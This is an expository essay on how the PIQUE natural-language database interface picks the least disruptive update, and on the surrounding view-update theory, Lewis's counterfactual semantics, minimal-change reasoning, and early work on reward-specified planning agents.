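The rule works because each line of the list comes from a single record in the root table. Brown's record leads to one department, and through it to one manager, and doesn't contribute to anyone else's line. Moving Brown edits the Employees table, which is a root, so that candidate has no potential side effects. Making Baker the manager of Sales edits the Departments table. No arrow leads from Departments to Employees, and one department record can contribute to any number of lines, as it does for Brown, Smith and Pullum. PIQUE therefore ranks this candidate lower.

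Taken literally, the rule overlooks changes elsewhere in the same line. Suppose the list had shown departments as well as managers. Moving Brown would still edit the root table, so the rule would find no side effects. But his line would change from Sales and Jones to Marketing and Baker, though the user asked only for a new manager. The rule covers only the other lines of the list, so the other columns need a separate check. The paper's version is probably a simplification, since Davidson and Kaplan mention that Davidson's doctoral thesis, also from 1983, distinguishes several types of side effect and gives graphical conditions for each.

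Keller (1984), in a thesis draft on changing databases through views, uses the same idea of a root and almost the same example, but reaches the opposite result. Keller adds the key of every table to the view, so each employee's line includes the name of a department. A request to change only the manager then implies that the employee should stay in the same department. The system must either give the whole department a new manager or reject the request, and a database administrator chooses which when setting up the view. So whether Brown keeps his department depends on whether the user's view includes it.

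### Moving Adams to Los Angeles

Brown's transcript is the first of four that Davidson and Kaplan print. The second uses their larger database, in which Inventory is in San Diego and Marketing is in Los Angeles. The user asks where the employees are, then asks the system to move Adams from San Diego to Los Angeles.

The database records a location for each department but not for each person, so PIQUE finds two candidates for changing Adams's location to Los Angeles. It can move his department, Inventory, or transfer him to Marketing, which is already there. The schema marks a department's location as static, which puts the first candidate in the second-worst tier. That candidate also has potential side effects, because other people could work in Inventory, but Davidson and Kaplan treat changing a static location as the stronger objection. PIQUE transfers Adams, and the new list differs from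 the old one only in his location.

Adams is the only person in Inventory, so moving the department would have produced exactly the same list, and neither candidate has any actual side effects on the view. A label in the schema decides between them, supported by the effect on colleagues in the department, although Adams has none. Davidson and Kaplan write that PIQUE has again fulfilled the request exactly. This is true of the list, but Adams now works in Marketing.

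### A number that is already taken

In the third transcript, the user asks to give Smith employee number 103, which belongs to Adams. PIQUE finds only one candidate, which falls in the worst tier, so PIQUE rejects the request.

Adams's record is new to the user, but the explanation uses only kinds of information the conversation has already covered. Davidson and Kaplan intend all of PIQUE's explanations to work this way. The message in the transcript falls a little short, since it abbreviates the column names and ends with the broken rule in database notation, as an arrow from employee number to employee.

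### Choosing between vice presidents

The fourth request is to replace Lasker with Kline as the vice president in charge of Sales. The user's list draws on one table that places departments in divisions and another that assigns vice presidents to divisions. A division can contain several departments and can also have several vice presidents, so a record in either table may match more than one record in the other. The graph has no arrows and therefore no root, and the rule can't clear either candidate:

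| Candidate | Potential side effect | Actual side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kline takes over Lasker's division | Other departments could get a different vice president | Kline replaces Lasker as vice president for Inventory |
| Sales moves to Kline's division | Sales could gain or lose other vice presidents | Hannan also becomes a vice president for Sales |

PIQUE ranks the candidates by their potential side effects and finds no single best one. It then describes the options to the user by their actual side effects, which the user can recognise as changes to particular lines of the list. It would describe potential side effects only if there were no actual ones. Its question to the user doesn't mention divisions. The transcripts show table and column names at intermediate stages, but Davidson and Kaplan included those for their readers, and PIQUE would hide them in normal use. If the user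 can't decide, PIQUE abandons the request.

The four tiers contain no rule for weighing one kind of side effect against another, or many side effects against few. If Lasker's division had thirty departments, the first candidate would change the vice president of twenty-nine departments the user hadn't mentioned, but would still be in the same tier as the second. This matters less when PIQUE lets the user choose, because the list of changes beside the first candidate would be much longer.

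Describing options by their effect on the list doesn't work when the effects are identical, as they would be if Baker ran two departments and Brown could join either. PIQUE could explain the difference only by introducing a new concept, which its conservative user model is supposed to prevent.

PIQUE follows the same policy for warnings and must tell the user about any side effects its action has on the view. None of the four transcripts shows such a warning, but a small change to Brown's case would produce one. If Baker didn't already run a department, there would be nowhere to move Brown, and putting Baker in charge of Sales would be the only candidate. PIQUE would go ahead, and Smith and Pullum would still get a new manager, but this time PIQUE would tell the user immediately.

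### The 1981 version

Kaplan and Davidson's earlier program counted actual side effects by trying each candidate on the current data and listing the unrequested deletions, insertions and replacements in the user's view. In their version of the example, Adams works in Sales with Brown, and Smith works in Inventory. Promoting Baker has one side effect, because Adams also gets Baker as his manager. Moving Brown has none, so the program moves him, just as PIQUE does. If Adams had worked anywhere else, the program would have found no side effects for either candidate.

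The 1981 program used the number and type of side effects, and it treated changes to the user's view as more severe than changes elsewhere in the database. This view was broader than PIQUE's current view because it covered everything the user had looked at in earlier requests. If an action changed the answer to any previous question, the program notified the user. It didn't yet check semantic constraints, so it couldn't have used the rule about employee numbers to reject Smith's request.

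Counting has the advantage of distinguishing a change that affects one colleague from one that affects thirty. Replacing counts with tiers made PIQUE's behaviour more consistent but lost that distinction. Kaplan and Davidson saw "no obvious reason" to assume that their heuristics were optimal or complete, and hoped a more formal analysis would suggest better ones.

In *Natural Language Database Updates* (1982), Salveter and Maier pointed to a different limitation of Kaplan and Davidson's program, which understood only verbs that were essentially synonyms for database operations, such as "change". People also use verbs like "schedule" and "cancel", which can call for several kinds of change at once. Salveter and Maier proposed writing out the possible changes for each verb in advance, as a diagram with branches for the different cases.

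Their main example is a request to schedule an appointment with James Parker on April 13. The program looks Parker up and finds that he works for the company, so it adds the meeting to his appointments as well as the user's and sends him a message. It asks where the meeting will take place, to determine whether to reserve a room, and whether to notify the user's supervisor. The user didn't explicitly request any of these extra changes. A program that minimized unrequested changes could rank them as side effects to avoid, though a good secretary would make most of them without being told. But someone has to write a diagram for each sense of each verb, which is the kind of work PIQUE's designers wanted to avoid.

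### Evidence that the ranking works

According to Davidson and Kaplan, Davidson's thesis contains theorems for comparing the side effects of different candidates and proves that certain candidates are optimal. Such a proof can show that no other candidate does better by a given measure of side effects, but it would take evidence from users to determine whether they want the candidate that does best by that measure.

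Neither the 1981 paper nor the 1983 paper contains such evidence or reports an error rate. Davidson and Kaplan evaluate PIQUE by argument, and they are most convincing on how easily the program could move to a new database. Only two of its five main modules, the grammar and the schema, would need to change, and a program that only answered questions would need those changes too. PIQUE handles a limited range of requests. It can process deletions and replacements, but it handles relative clauses and the passive voice only in simple cases, if at all.

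Davidson and Kaplan defend PIQUE's choices by arguing that its emphasis on side effects keeps its actions visible to the user and prevents unexpected results. They write that the ranking is sufficient "in most cases", but they don't say how many cases they tried. The transcripts don't show how often it is sufficient either, because each one illustrates a different feature of the program. They say the result of Brown's transfer matches the user's wishes, but this user is imaginary, and the only evidence of his wishes is the request itself.

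A later paper, *A natural language interface for performing database updates* (Davidson, 1984), may go further. It presents more examples of an implemented system and discusses how effective the method is overall, though its abstract mentions no measurements.

The lack of testing was normal for the field. Copestake and Sparck Jones reviewed the field in 1990 and found very little published work on the practical testing of programs that let people use databases in English. They cited only two papers specifically about updates, one by Davidson and Kaplan and one by Salveter and Maier. They thought limited testing was reasonable for exploratory research, because building a system robust enough for real users takes a lot of resources. But they argued that the percentage of sample questions a program translates correctly is no substitute for serious testing with real users.

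Copestake and Sparck Jones describe a cheaper kind of experiment, in which people believe they are using a computer while a person secretly translates their questions. A similar study could have tested PIQUE's ranking. Researchers could have shown people only the list of employees and managers, collected the changes they requested, and then explained the departments and asked which of the possible results they had wanted.

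## When is there an action without side effects?

PIQUE can pick a change that leaves the rest of the user's list alone only if such a change exists. Database researchers had been studying since the 1970s when such changes exist and how to choose among several. They studied views in general rather than requests in English, so their results apply to any program that turns a request about a simplified picture of data into changes to the data itself.

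As before, D is the database, F computes the user's view from it, and u is the change the user asks for. Write T(u) for the change that the system actually makes to the stored tables. The translation is exact when

F(T(u)(D)) = u(F(D)).

Moving Brown to Marketing meets this condition, but putting Baker in charge of Sales doesn't. An exact translation has no side effects inside the user's view, but the equation doesn't limit side effects outside the view. A system that moved Brown and doubled Adams's salary would also satisfy the equation, since the list doesn't show salaries.

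### None, one or many

Sometimes no permitted database could produce the list the user wants. Suppose the list had also shown departments, and the user wanted Brown to stay in Sales under Baker while Smith stayed in Sales under Jones. Sales would need two managers, but the database allows only one per department. Keller's *Choosing a View Update Translator by Dialog at View Definition Time* (1986) traces such cases to joins, where several lines of the view can depend on the same stored record. Views that only select rows or columns from a table never force side effects on the user's list.

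At the other extreme, a view that hides nothing has at most one exact translation for each request. In a newsgroup post, Harakiri (2002) describes a table that stores two numbers, x and y, and a view that shows x + y and 2x + 3y. If a user adds a row to the view with the values 5 and 10, the system has to solve two equations, and the only solution is x = 5 and y = 0.

Most views leave out some of the data, so several different databases can produce the same view. In *On the Updatability of Relational Views*, Dayal and Bernstein (1978) formally defined correct translation and worked out which view definitions guarantee it. They found very few, "even fewer, in fact, than intuition might suggest", partly because they required the translation to be unique, a choice they admitted made them uncomfortable.

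Their later work used the term "clean source" for a stored record that the system can change without affecting any other line of the view. Brown's record in the employee table is a clean source for his line, but the Sales record isn't. PIQUE's graph rule checks for a very similar property, using the schema instead of the data.

### Keller's five criteria

Keller took a different approach, which was to list every sensible translation instead of insisting on one. A translation has to satisfy five criteria, and most of the silly ways to move Brown break at least one of them:

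| Criterion | What it rules out in Brown's case |
|---|---|
| No side effects on unrelated records | Deleting Adams's record as well |
| No record changed more than once | Moving Brown to Inventory and then to Marketing |
| No unnecessary changes | Creating an empty department along the way |
| No replacement that a simpler one could stand in for | Changing Brown's salary along with his department |
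| No deletion and insertion in the same table where a replacement would do | Deleting Brown and adding a new Brown in Marketing |

The criteria apply to the stored tables, so unlike the exactness equation they also limit side effects outside the user's view. They leave only the simplest translations, but often more than one. Keller enumerated these translations for a large class of views and concluded that the problem is "inherently ambiguous". Two views with nearly the same structure can need different translations because of what their data means. He therefore proposed that the database administrator choose the translation when setting up the view.

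### Holding something constant

In *Update Semantics of Relational Views* (1981), Bancilhon and Spyratos precisely described the administrator's decision as choosing some information that updates must not change.

That information has to be a complement of the user's view, meaning that the two together are enough to reconstruct the whole database. Write C(D) for the complement. If two permitted databases differ, then they must differ in F, in C or in both. To carry out a request, the system looks for a permitted database D′ with

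F(D′) = u(F(D)) and C(D′) = C(D).

At most one action has no side effects, because the view and the complement together identify it. If there is no such action, the system rejects the request rather than make a change with side effects.

A copy of the entire database is a complement of every view, but holding it constant would prevent all changes. Bancilhon and Spyratos prove that if one complement contains less information than another, the smaller one permits every request that the larger one does, with the same results, and may permit others. They also prove that a view has a single smallest complement, which would capture exactly what the user can't see, only when the view shows everything or nothing. Otherwise, a designer has several complements to choose from, none of which contains the others, and they can lead to different results.

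Their example is a company that records the cost, sale price, profit and profit rate of each product. A user who sees only products and costs asks to cut all costs by 10%. Suppose one product costs $100 and sells for $150:

| Held constant | Cost | Sale price | Profit | Profit as a share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | $100 | $150 | $50 | 50% |
| Sale price | $90 | $150 | $60 | 67% |
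| Profit | $90 | $140 | $50 | 56% |
| Profit rate | $90 | $135 | $45 | 50% |

The user sees a cost of $90 under each of these policies, so none of them has a side effect that the user can see. Customers might pay $135 or $150 depending on the policy, but the user can't see that difference. A pricing policy would help to choose between them, but a perfect model of what the user can see would not, because they differ only in what the user can't see.

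Bancilhon and Spyratos also prove that, under certain conditions, every policy for translating requests holds some complement constant. The user must be able to combine any two allowed requests into one, and to return the view to its earlier state after any request. The system must translate every request exactly, treat two requests in succession like the combined one, and leave the database unchanged when a request would leave the view unchanged. Conversely, every complement yields such a policy for a suitable set of requests.

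Two databases belong to the same group if the requests a given policy allows can turn one into the other. The policy's complement is the label of a database's group. No allowed request can change this label, because allowed requests never lead out of a group. Any two different databases that share a view also have different labels. If they were in the same group, a request could turn one into the other without changing the view, which the policy forbids.

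### Brown's transfer, worked through

The constant-complement method applies to Brown if each manager runs only one department and each department has at least one employee.

Suppose the administrator holds the department table and everyone's salary constant. These form a complement of the list of employees and managers, because the list gives each employee's manager, the department table gives the one department that this manager runs, and the salaries complete the employee records. The user asks for the list to show Baker as Brown's manager. Baker must still run Marketing, so Brown has to move there. Smith and Pullum remain in Sales, so no department is empty and the result is allowed. The method forces the same transfer that PIQUE chose.

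The administrator could instead hold the employee table constant. This table is also a complement, because every department has an employee whose line on the list shows who manages it. With the table held constant, Brown and Smith must both stay in Sales. But the requested list has Baker beside Brown and Jones beside Smith, which would give Sales two managers. No permitted database fits, so the system rejects the request.

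The derivation is sound for the example's data, but it depends on its assumptions more than it appears to. In the original dialogue, Baker took over Sales and kept Marketing, which a rule of one department per manager forbids before anyone considers side effects. Without the rule, the department table and the salaries no longer form a complement, because a manager's name might not identify a single department.

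Bancilhon and Spyratos also require a request to work in every permitted database, not just the current one. If Brown were the only employee in Sales, moving him would leave the department empty. Strictly, the request needs a condition, such as changing Brown's manager only if Jones has other staff and Baker already runs a department. Their own example of an update similarly fires an employee only if someone else works in the same department.

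The effects of a request to swap Jones and Baker throughout the list depend on the complement. If the employee table is held constant, the two managers trade departments. If the department table and salaries are held constant, Brown, Smith and Pullum move to Marketing and White moves to Sales. Both changes produce the same list, but two people change jobs in the first case and four in the second. A request to permute the managers can therefore be translated when the department table is fixed, because the staff can move instead. Bancilhon and Spyratos write that it can't, but their own definition allows it.

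### What users can undo

Complements are hard to explain to somebody who has only seen a list of names, but Lechtenbörger found an equivalent condition that is easier to grasp. According to the summary in *On the Translatability of View Updates* (Franconi and Guagliardo, 2012), a system can translate view updates under a constant complement precisely when users can undo all the effects of those updates through further view updates.

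One direction follows almost immediately from the definition. If the complement never changed and the user restores the old list, the database returns to its original state, because the list and the complement together determine it. After Brown's transfer, the user can ask for Jones to be his manager again. Jones runs only Sales, so Brown returns to Sales, even if the user doesn't know about departments. If Jones ran both Sales and Support, the restored list would look the same whichever of the two Brown ended up in, and the user couldn't tell whether the undo had worked.

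In the explanation that Harakiri quotes, Lechtenbörger cautions that users can undo their changes in theory, but the language for making requests might not let them express the necessary request. Lechtenbörger also points out that effects invisible in one user's view may be visible in somebody else's. In a shared database, the person who made the request may therefore be the last to notice a problem.

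In an earlier post, *View updating in practice?*, Lechtenbörger (2002) called view updates dangerous in most situations because users can't understand what is going on. One of his examples is a view that hides some columns, from which users delete records they don't know completely. If someone deletes Pullum's line from the list and the system deletes his employee record, his salary is deleted too, and adding "Pullum, Jones" to the list again won't restore it.

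A change can be undone without being exact. In a company where one person can head several departments, a system might always change an employee's manager by replacing the department head. Changing Brown's manager then also changes Smith's and Pullum's, though a request to change Brown's back to Jones restores theirs too. Lechtenbörger's result is about exact translations, so it doesn't justify these side effects. Undoing a change also restores only the data. Returning Brown's record to Sales doesn't reverse a move to Los Angeles that he has already made.

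### Reasonable changes that the principle forbids

The constant-complement principle can seem too strict for ordinary business. *Properties and Update Semantics of Consistent Views* (Gottlob, Paolini and Zicari, 1985) describes a store whose database lists every item in stock by piece number. A vendor's view shows only how many unbroken pieces of each product are available. When the vendor sells one, the system removes the lowest-numbered piece, which has been in the warehouse longest.

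This is a sensible policy, but no complement can stay constant under it. Suppose the store has pieces 66 and 87 of some product, and a sale leaves piece 87. If the store had started with pieces 50 and 87, the vendor would have seen the same number in stock, and a sale would also have left piece 87. A complement would need to have a different value for each starting database and keep that value through the sale. But both sales end in the same database, which can have only one complement value.

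The same argument rules out deleting Pullum's record. Two databases that differ only in his salary give the same list. Deleting his record makes them identical. A system that followed the principle could never let a user of the list remove an employee in this way.

Gottlob and colleagues therefore proposed a wider class, called consistent views. In a consistent view, the starting database and the final state of the view are enough to determine the final database, whatever steps the user took in between. An update may destroy hidden information, as long as the policy determines what is lost. The store's policy meets this condition because, if the vendor has sold three pieces, they must be the three with the lowest numbers. Updates under a constant complement are the special case in which no hidden information is lost.

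As an example that fails the test, suppose the system instead removes the piece with the highest number and gives each new piece the next number after the highest in stock. The store has pieces 66 and 87. If the vendor sells a piece and then buys one, the system removes piece 87 and adds piece 67, leaving 66 and 67. If the vendor buys first, the system adds piece 88 and then removes it, leaving 66 and 87. The vendor sees two pieces in stock either way, but the databases differ. Gottlob and colleagues prove that a view is consistent exactly when any two procedures with the same effect on the view also have the same effect on the database.

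Under this weaker standard, a system may delete Pullum, but it may not also let the user add him back with a salary the system made up, because that would restore the list but not the database. Users lose the ability to undo. For example, the vendor cannot put piece 66 back. Gottlob and colleagues don't claim that their class covers every reasonable view.

*Updating XML Views Published over Relational Databases* (Wang, Rundensteiner and Mani, 2005) drops the restriction on hidden changes, calling it "too restrictive to be practical", and requires only that a translation have no side effects inside the view. This is close to PIQUE's standard, and it permits all three pricing policies. Umeå University's 2008 research project *View update by cooperation in component based database systems* kept the constant complement as the "gold standard" but sought to allow other updates with the cooperation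 of every user they would affect.

What strictness rules out also depends on how a researcher defines a complement. Brennan (2022), in *Re-looking at the View Update Problem*, considers an employee table keyed by Social Security number and a view that hides those numbers for privacy. Under the definition Cosmadakis and Papadimitriou used in the 1980s, nobody could add an employee through that view, because the visible columns don't determine the missing number. Brennan would leave the number blank, which works only if the database accepts a record with no key.

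### How hard it is to find one

Even where a suitable translation exists, it may be hard to compute. *The impact of the constant complement approach towards view updating* (2015), a set of notes on Lechtenbörger's 2003 paper of the same name, cites a 1988 proof that it is undecidable in general whether a view update has a unique translation, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every view and every request.

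Restricting the kind of view makes the question easier to answer. Cosmadakis and Papadimitriou studied a single table with two views, each of which keeps some of its columns. They found exact conditions under which a system can insert, delete or replace a row while holding one view constant. Franconi and Guagliardo extended this to any number of such views and more general rules about the data, still with a single stored table.

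Cosmadakis and Papadimitriou also proved that finding a minimum complement, meaning one with the fewest columns, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is much easier to remove columns from a complement one at a time until removing any other would stop it from being a complement, but the result may have more columns than necessary. An administrator would choose a complement only once for each view, so a slow search might be acceptable.

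Deletions are a more pressing problem because the search may have to be repeated for each request. In *On Propagation of Deletions and Annotations Through Views*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2002) asked whether a system can remove one row from a view without losing any others. They proved that, for views that combine joins with dropped columns, even deciding whether this is possible is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

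Suppose one table puts people in groups, another gives groups access to files, and the view lists which people can open which files. An administrator asks to remove Ann's access to a file that she can open through 20 different groups. For each group, the system can either take Ann out of it or take away the group's access to the file, so there are 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. Taking Ann out of a group may also remove her access to other files, and taking away the group's access may lock out other people, unless they have another route to the file. These overlapping routes make the problem hard. The list of employees and managers has no overlapping routes, since each line comes from one employee record and one department record.

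More recent work has made such searches more practical. In *Is Integer Linear Programming All You Need for Deletion Propagation?*, Makhija and Gatterbauer (2024) express many versions of the deletion problem as a single kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Their method runs in polynomial time on all the versions already known to be easy, but the hard versions can still take exponential time in the worst case.

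## Is the least disruptive action the one the user meant?

A program that always found the action with the fewest side effects could still do something the user didn't want. Kaplan and Davidson expect the least disruptive action to be the one the user meant, for a reason they take from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are sentences about what would be the case if something false were true.

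### Kangaroos and nearest worlds

In his book *Counterfactuals* (1973), Lewis discusses the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over." His theory uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, and orders them by how closely they resemble the actual world. A counterfactual "if A, then C" is true when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. (It is also true if A holds in no world at all.)

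In the nearest worlds where kangaroos have no tails, they don't use crutches, because that would be a further departure from how things are. They also don't leave the same tracks in the sand as they do now, because that would be inconsistent with having no tails.

Kaplan and Davidson read a request as a counterfactual combined with a speech act, meaning something a person does by speaking. "Change the teacher of CS345 from Smith to Jones" raises the question of how the database would differ if Jones taught the course, and asks the system to put the database in that state. Davidson and Kaplan later matched the parts of PIQUE to three notions from Lewis. The last column applies them to Brown:

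| Lewis's notion | Part of PIQUE | Brown's new manager |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility: which worlds to consider | Candidate actions | Baker takes over Sales, or Brown joins Marketing |
| Consistency: which worlds are possible | Semantic constraints | Each employee has one department |
| Distance: how far each world is from ours | Pragmatic guidelines and side effects | Smith and Pullum lose Jones as manager, or keep him |

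The match is loose, especially for distance. Lewis compares whole worlds, but PIQUE checks for side effects only in the user's view, so Brown's move from San Francisco to Los Angeles adds nothing to the distance. Potential side effects also don't really measure the distance between two states, because they don't depend on the current data. The 1981 program counted actual side effects, so it was closer to Lewis in this respect.

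Ties also matter more for requests than for counterfactuals. In Lewis's theory, two worlds can be equally near, and then it may not be true of either one that it would have come about. That is acceptable in a theory of what sentences mean, but a program has to leave the database in one particular state, so PIQUE has to ask the user about the vice presidents.

### From nearest to intended

Lewis's theory is about which counterfactuals are true, not what people want. A program needs another assumption to conclude that the user meant the nearest state. A plausible one is that people mention the changes they want. The user who asked about Brown had five lines in front of him and asked to change one, which is some evidence that he wanted the other four to stay the same.

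This reasoning works only for things the user could have mentioned. If he had never heard of the departments, his silence about them is no evidence of whether he wanted Brown to change departments. People also leave out things they expect to happen automatically. Someone who asks a colleague to book a flight doesn't usually add that the airline should be paid.

### Nixon and the button

Unmentioned consequences were a problem for Lewis's theory too. In a 1975 review of *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Kit Fine considered the sentence "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust." Most people would accept it, assuming the button was connected to the missiles. But a world in which Nixon presses the button and nothing happens seems far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Bennett's *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* describes a version in which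 the signal fails in the wire and Nixon then changes his mind. If the nearest world is the most similar one, the sentence seems to be false.

Lewis replied in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) that the relevant kind of similarity isn't an overall impression. He proposed an order of priorities for comparing worlds:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that exactly matches our world as large as possible.
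3. Avoid small, local violations of those laws.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters people care about greatly.

The world with the war matches ours exactly until a small violation of the laws of nature leads Nixon to press the button. War then follows by the ordinary laws. Stopping the signal would take a second small violation, and the world afterwards would resemble ours only approximately, because Nixon would remember pressing the button and his fingerprints would be on it. Removing every such trace would restore the exact match but take a large violation, so the world with the war is the nearest. Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply works in every case.

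A program that minimizes changes can make the mistake in Fine's example. Given Salveter and Maier's request to schedule an appointment with James Parker, it could add the meeting to the user's calendar without telling Parker.

Lewis's priorities would help if the program had a rule that scheduling a meeting leads to a message. Not sending the message would then count as a violation, and sending it wouldn't count as an unwanted side effect. But somebody would have to supply that rule, because PIQUE's constraints don't cover what normally follows from an action.

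PIQUE's tiers don't distinguish between a few side effects and many, much as Lewis gives little weight to approximate similarity. Lewis could disregard it because he was trying to explain which counterfactuals are true, but a company would probably care whether an action had a few side effects or many.

Lewis worked out his priorities partly from counterfactuals that people already accept. Researchers could do the same for requests by collecting examples, finding out which action each person meant, and looking for an ordering that fits. Without such evidence, "nearest" depends on someone's impression of what counts as a small change, and Fine's example shows that impressions of similarity can mislead.

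### How many changes is one change?

A count of changes also depends on how the database divides facts into records. In the original two tables, giving Sales to Baker and moving Brown to Marketing each take one edit. If the company instead kept everything in one table, with each employee's manager listed beside the department, giving Sales to Baker would take three edits, one each for Brown, Smith and Pullum. Moving Brown would take two, because both his department and his manager would change.

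Now suppose the company keeps the original tables but adds a security badge table that repeats each employee's department. Moving Brown then takes two edits, while giving Sales to Baker still takes one.

| How the company stores the facts | Edits to give Sales to Baker | Edits to move Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Two tables | 1 | 1 |
| One wide table | 3 | 2 |
| Two tables plus badge records | 1 | 2 |

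Each candidate has the same effect on the company in all three cases, but a rule that minimizes edits would result in a tie in the first case, moving Brown in the second and promoting Baker in the third. Kaplan and Davidson avoid part of this problem by giving more weight to changes in the user's view than to changes elsewhere in the database.

The layout of the view can still affect the count. If Sales had thirty employees, a list with one line per employee would show 29 unrequested changes after Baker took over. A list with one line per manager, naming that manager's staff, would differ from the requested list in only two lines, Jones's and Baker's.

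Whether there are any side effects at all doesn't depend on the layout, provided that both layouts contain the same information. Let h convert one layout into the other without losing anything. Then

F(D′) = u(F(D)) exactly when h(F(D′)) = h(u(F(D))).

An action that produces exactly the requested list in one layout therefore also produces it in the other. This is an advantage of PIQUE's tiers over the 1981 program's counts, because the tiers depend only on whether a candidate can have side effects on the view.

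### New York and the baseball team

Two requests can have the same form but call for different actions. Keller's examples are a manager in New York and the manager of a company baseball team. Suppose one table records each employee's office and whether they play on the team. The New York manager sees only the employees in New York, and the team manager sees only the players. Each view selects the records with a particular value in one column.

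Now each manager deletes the same person from the list. The New York manager probably means the person has left the company, so the system should delete the record. The team manager probably means the person no longer plays baseball, so the system should change "yes" to "no" in the team column. Deleting the record would also take the person off the team, but it would wrongly remove them from the company's records.

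Neither action has a side effect on the list that the manager sees, because in both cases one line disappears and the others stay the same. Other general rules don't work for both requests either:

| Rule | New York list | Baseball list |
|---|---|---|
| Probable meaning | Delete the record | Change the team column |
| Answer a deletion only with deletions, as in the 1981 program | Delete the record | Delete the record |
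| Change as few stored values as possible | Change the office | Change the team column |

The rule of changing as few values as possible would transfer the New York employee to another office, but it wouldn't determine which one. Occasionally a transfer might be right, since the manager could be removing someone who has moved to Chicago. Knowing what the two lists are for makes one reading more likely but not certain.

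Keller shared Kaplan and Davidson's general aim of choosing a new state "as close as possible" to the old one under some measure. He discussed the role of meaning in more detail in *The Role of Semantics in Translating View Updates*, published in January 1986. Under his method, the database administrator who sets up a view decides whether a deletion from the view should delete the record or change it. If the administrator chooses a change, the system prompts for the column to change and, if there are several possibilities, the new value.

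Keller did find one useful clue in the structure. He suggested that the system highlight columns where only one new value would remove the record from the view, because the administrator is more likely to want to change those. The team column has only one such value, "no", but an employee who leaves the New York office could go to any of several others. The clue gives the right answer for both lists here, but it would fail if the company had only two offices.

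The choice between deleting a record and changing it is still hard to automate. *Making View Update Strategies Programmable* (2018) gives this choice as an example of why no practical system fully supports updates through views, despite decades of research.

### When a request contains "or"

Minimal change can also give odd results when a sentence contains "or". Marianne Winslett's *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (1988) applied the idea to predicting the effects of actions. Her method compares which facts change, not how many. It rejects an outcome if another outcome that fits the description changes only some of the same facts.

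The method treats "or" as "one but not both". Suppose p and q are both false, and an action makes "p or q" true. The method accepts an outcome in which only p or only q becomes true. It rejects the outcome in which both become true, because that includes all the changes in either of the other outcomes, plus one more.

A well-known counterexample to Winslett's method, usually credited to computer scientist Raymond Reiter, is a coin dropped on a chessboard. The coin can touch a black square, a white square or both, but the method rules out both. Suppose the coin is already on a black square, and someone picks it up and drops it again. If we know only that the coin will touch black or white, the method predicts no change, because that was already true before the drop.

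Critics including Andreas Herzig and Omar Rifi argued in the late 1990s that minimal change was too restrictive for such cases. A more permissive method allows all three outcomes, but its predictions are less precise.

This problem is less serious for many requests because the system can often choose the result. If a user says "Make sure Smith or Pullum has a key to the stockroom", giving a key to one of them is enough, and if Smith already has one, nothing needs to change. But the system can't choose where a coin lands, so it needs to consider every possible outcome.

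Conditional instructions are harder. A person who says "If Smith or Pullum calls, put him through" wants either caller put through. Suppose Smith calls every day and Pullum almost never does. A system that considered only the nearest situation in which one of them calls might consider only Smith.

Philosophers call the missing principle Simplification. It allows someone to infer both "if A, then C" and "if B, then C" from "if A or B, then C". Lewis's theory doesn't guarantee this, and adding it causes a new problem. The theory also allows Interchange, which means replacing the "if" part of a counterfactual with anything logically equivalent. Since A is equivalent to "A and B, or A and not B", the two principles together produce an unwanted result:

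1. If Brown worked in Marketing, he would report to Baker.
2. By Interchange, the same would be true if Brown worked in Marketing and Baker had resigned, or Brown worked in Marketing and Baker had not resigned.
3. By Simplification, if Brown worked in Marketing and Baker had resigned, he would report to Baker.

The last line is clearly wrong. Ellis, Jackson and Pargetter (1977), in *An objection to possible-world semantics for counterfactual logics*, treated this conflict as a problem for the whole approach. Lewis replied in *Possible Worlds Rejoinder* (1977) that Fine had already offered three solutions. Lewis himself kept Interchange and questioned whether the sentences that seem to support Simplification have the logical form "if A or B, then C". On this view, "If Smith or Pullum calls" might be short for two separate instructions, and a program would have to split the sentence before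 looking for the nearest state.

*Counterfactuals without Possible Worlds?* reports that Fine's later work instead rejects Interchange, and describes possible worlds as still the standard way to analyse counterfactuals. PIQUE is somewhat closer to Fine than to Lewis here, because the candidates it considers depend on the request's wording as well as on what would make the request true.

### Why use the rule anyway?

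Kaplan and Davidson didn't expect the least disruptive action to be right every time. They acknowledged that a good choice might require knowledge of the world, the subject of the database, the user's goals and the earlier conversation. They defended the rule because it needs no special knowledge of a database's subject and they expected it to find a reasonable action in most cases.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. Answering Keller's questions takes effort, which is worthwhile when an administrator defines a view once and many people use it afterwards. He noted that this works less well for views that arise during a conversation in English, because the effort wouldn't be spread over many updates. For those views, he suggested using heuristics and user profiles to supply the answers, and cited Davidson's thesis.

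The rule is also fairly easy for users to understand. Someone who asks for a new manager for Brown can expect the other lines of the list to stay the same if possible, even without knowing how the company organises its departments. A system with detailed knowledge of the company might choose better on average, but its choices could be harder to predict.

These advantages support using the rule as a default that more specific information can override. For the baseball list, an administrator could specify once that deleting a player changes only the team column. The system could still use the general rule for Brown, because the other lines on his list give some evidence of what the user wanted to keep.

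## How does the idea work for agents that plan many steps?

Moving Brown to Marketing takes one edit, so PIQUE only has to compare single changes. An agent that plans a route across a city, or a long series of commands, has to choose among whole sequences of actions, and a side effect can happen at any step. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, develop a similar idea for such agents, treating an instruction as evidence of what the user expects to happen, given what the user believes the agent can do.

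They describe tasks as Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of planning when actions have uncertain results. Each process has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards from the starting state, and more than one policy can be optimal.

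The reward function takes the place of the request. The user chooses the rewards, and the agent looks for a policy that maximizes their total.

### Two models of one task

Someone who writes a reward function has to predict what the agent will do with it. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore use two models of the task. The human's model contains the user's beliefs about the available actions and their effects, so it corresponds to the user's view in a database. The agent plans with the robot's model, though the "robot" can be any AI agent.

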